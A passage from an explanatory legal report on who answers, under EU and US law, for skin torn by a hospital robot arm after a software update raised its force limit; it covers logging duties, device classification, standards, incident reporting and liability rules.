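The rules on logs have a similar weakness. *Article 12* (Future of Life Institute) requires systems to be designed to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* (Mishcon de Reya) requires manufacturers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is long enough to discover a skin tear under a bandage. But the Act does not specifically require a robot to record the control mode, the authorised operator or the force on the skin, so a log could meet the general requirement and still leave the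 main dispute unresolved.

If the Class I arm's software counts as AI, one duty already applies. The amended Article 4 requires hospitals to take measures that support AI literacy among their staff, taking into account the patients on whom they use the system. The Omnibus softened this duty, so hospitals need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy. A one-hour general talk about AI might be enough, even if it didn't cover how the cradle behaves on damp skin.

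### What does US law require?

The FDA also uses three classes. Class I devices must meet general requirements, such as quality control and accurate labelling. Class II devices may also need special controls, and many need clearance through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices, the riskiest, usually need full approval based on evidence of safety and effectiveness.

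Federal rules put mains-powered patient lifts in Class II but exempt them from 510(k). A robot arm would not automatically qualify for that exemption, which does not apply if a device has a different intended use or works by a fundamentally different technology. An arm that plans its own movements works very differently from a motorised sling. The maker would probably have to find another comparable device or use De Novo classification, the FDA's route for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk.

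If a device needed clearance, its maker must submit a new 510(k) for any change, including a software update, that could significantly affect its safety. Doubling the permitted drag on a patient's skin looks like such a change, though the maker is the first to assess whether it is. Since 2022, Congress has let manufacturers get a plan for future changes authorised in advance. Such a plan would help the maker of the arm only if it covered the new limit and the tests supporting it.

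For delivery robots, the United States has no close counterpart to the Machinery Regulation. Employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free from recognised serious hazards, and companies rely heavily on voluntary standards.

Federal law also has no equivalent of Article 26. Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must maintain their equipment to an acceptable level of safety and quality, and a registered nurse must supervise and evaluate each patient's nursing care. That care includes whatever the robot does to the patient, but the supervision rule gives the nurse no explicit right to information about the robot's software.

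Recent state laws mostly concern what AI may be called. A 2025 Oregon law prohibits non-human entities, including AI agents, from using protected titles such as "registered nurse", but a company can still sell the same robot under another name. A California law, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI systems from implying that a licensed health professional is providing the care or advice. Neither law limits the force a robot may use, requires a log or determines who may command a robot.

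### What do technical standards leave open?

Standards turn general legal duties into tests and design rules. They are normally voluntary, but in the EU, a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard (one whose reference the Commission has published for a particular law) is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. In the US, a manufacturer can cite FDA-recognised standards in its application. Courts can find a product defective even if it met every standard.

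| Standard | What it covers | Edition | Gap for the leg-holding arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | 2014; a revision covering service robots more widely has been in preparation | The 2014 edition excludes medical devices |
| IEC 60601-1 | Medical electrical equipment in general | 2005, amended in 2012 and 2020 | Leaves the specific forces to the maker's risk analysis |
| IEC 80601-2-78 | Medical robots for rehabilitation, assessment, compensation or alleviation | 2019, amended in 2024 | Written for robots that help with a patient's movement functions |
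| IEC TR 60601-4-1 | Degrees of autonomy in medical equipment | 2017 | A technical report that gives guidance and sets no requirements |

VEMOTION, which exercises weakened legs, fits IEC 80601-2-78 much better than an arm that only holds a leg still. The arm's manufacturer can use parts of the standard but has to justify in its own risk analysis which parts apply.

The report on autonomy breaks a task into functions such as monitoring, generating options, selecting an option and carrying it out. In the dressing change, the robot generates a plan, the nurse selects it and the robot carries it out. This describes the division of work more precisely than calling the arm "semi-autonomous". Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch want universal levels of autonomy for healthcare robots, partly to make responsibility easier to assign. Levels would only partly help with that, because two arms at the same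 level could have very different force limits.

These standards require the manufacturer to consider foreseeable patients, but none sets force limits for holding patients who are frail or numb. They also don't specify who should control the robot when several people are at the bedside. The Machinery Regulation's rule on control positions prevents two control panels from working at once, but it doesn't specify whether the physician or the nurse should use the active one.

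### Who has to report the torn skin?

In the EU, the manufacturer of a medical device must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. An incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. A small skin tear that heals under a dressing may not qualify by itself, but the next patient could lose much more skin, so the manufacturer would have difficulty justifying a decision not to report it.

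EU device law counts inadequate information from the manufacturer as an incident, as well as malfunctions. A notice that mentions "smoother lowering" but not the doubled limit fits that definition. The manufacturer might argue that nothing had malfunctioned, since the arm did what version 4.2 was programmed to do, but that argument is weak under this definition. Hospitals' duties depend on national law. Germany, for example, requires professional users and operators to report suspected serious incidents.

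The AI Act leaves the reporting of physical injuries from medical devices to device law. For robots that are only machines, the Commission has to add similar reporting duties to machinery law. In draft guidance on serious AI incidents, the European Commission (2025) interprets the existing AI rules broadly. It lists unexpected system behaviour as an example of an incident or malfunction, and it includes harm that a system caused indirectly.

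US hospitals have 10 working days to report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to. They must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but normally report a serious injury only to the manufacturer. An injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent damage. The hospital must therefore report the man's torn flap if he needs a skin graft to prevent permanent damage, but probably not if a dressing is enough.

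The manufacturer has 30 days to report a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. The FDA's rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet specifications or otherwise perform as intended. Since the arm stayed within its new limit, a minor tear could go unreported in the US, though it would be harder to leave unreported in Europe. The hospital can still report it voluntarily.

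### Who pays for the injury?

The man can allege that the nurse was negligent, that the hospital is liable for her negligence or was itself negligent, or that the arm was defective.

**Negligence** means failing to take the care the law expects and causing harm as a result. A court would compare the nurse with a reasonably careful nurse in the same situation. Any training she had in checking the skin would count against her, but not knowing about the update would help her defence, because a careful nurse would not have known about it either. The trainee's case is easier to defend.

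**The hospital** usually pays for the negligence of its employees at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong, a rule US law calls respondeat superior. The hospital can also be negligent in its own right, for instance by letting an untested update reach the ward or by providing too few staff. If a remote operator works for an outside company, the hospital may deny that she was its employee.

European countries have their own rules on hospital liability, and some make a claim considerably easier. German law presumes an error if a patient is injured by a risk that the hospital could fully control, and courts have applied this presumption to equipment and to the positioning of patients. The hospital would then have to rebut it, perhaps by arguing that a patient's fragile skin is not fully controllable.

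French public hospitals can be liable for harm caused by defective equipment even when they are not at fault. In 2000, a heated mattress with a faulty temperature control burned a 13-year-old boy during surgery in Besançon. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that EU product liability law did not prevent France from holding the hospital liable. Most US courts treat a hospital as a provider of services, not a seller of the devices it uses, so the patient has to prove negligence.

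**Product liability** concerns the arm itself. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date, and Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025. National laws may still differ on some points, such as whether a manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

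The directive helps the man in four ways. It expressly treats software as a product. It keeps the manufacturer liable for defects that arise from updates the manufacturer controls. A court assessing the arm must consider the specific needs of the people it is intended for, who plausibly include patients with thin skin. And if the man presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.

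If the manufacturer of a robot arm refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court has to presume that the arm was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this. The same presumption applies if the arm does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Where the law requires a log, a missing one can count as such a breach. A manufacturer that neglects its duties before the sale therefore has a weaker position after an accident.

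If the hospital bought its arm in November 2026, the 1985 directive would normally govern the claim. It lets manufacturers argue that the defect probably did not exist when they first supplied the product. Here the arm had a limit of 15 newtons on delivery, and the dangerous change came later. The man could reply that an update released after the cut-off date is a new product, but that argument is untested.

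### Would he win in Europe and in the United States?

For this comparison, assume that the new EU directive applies and that the US arm went through 510(k) clearance.

| Question | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What must he show against the manufacturer? | A defect, harm and a causal link; no need to prove carelessness | Depends on the state; usually an unreasonably dangerous design or an inadequate warning |
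| Can he obtain the tests behind the new limit? | By court order, if his claim is plausible and the request proportionate | Usually, through broad exchange of evidence before trial |
| Does a mistake by the nurse reduce what the manufacturer owes him? | No; the manufacturer may seek a contribution from others | In many states, yes |
| Does the hospital pay without proven negligence? | Sometimes, depending on the country | Usually not |

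The old limit of 15 newtons would be valuable evidence in both places. In the US, a patient who challenges a design often has to show that a reasonable alternative existed, and the manufacturer had been selling the version with the old limit until 2.10 that morning. The manufacturer could answer that the old version stopped too often and left legs hanging half lowered. The court would then have to weigh those needless stops against the risk to fragile skin, so the manufacturer's tests would matter a great deal.

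The nurse's possible mistake affects the two cases differently. Suppose a court finds that she should have checked the skin and assigns her 30 per cent of the fault and the manufacturer 70 per cent. Under the EU directive, the man can recover his full loss from the manufacturer. In a US state that limits each defendant to its own share, he would get 70 per cent from the manufacturer and have to claim the rest from the hospital. Lawyers in such a state have a stronger incentive to bring the nurse's conduct into the case, even if the hospital ends up paying.

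In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal law blocks many state claims over Class III devices that have passed the FDA's full approval process. A 510(k) clearance generally gives the manufacturer no such protection, so the man may have a better chance of suing over an arm that the FDA examined less thoroughly.

Causation is the weakest part of his claim in both systems, because no one can tell from the log whether his skin tore before the drag passed the old limit. If it tore before then, his lawyers would have to argue that even the old limit was unsafe for a man who had taken steroids for years. An EU court could ease his burden of proof if technical complexity made causation excessively difficult to prove, but he would still have to show that his explanation was likely. Both sides' experts would largely be estimating, because there are no measured limits for skin like his.
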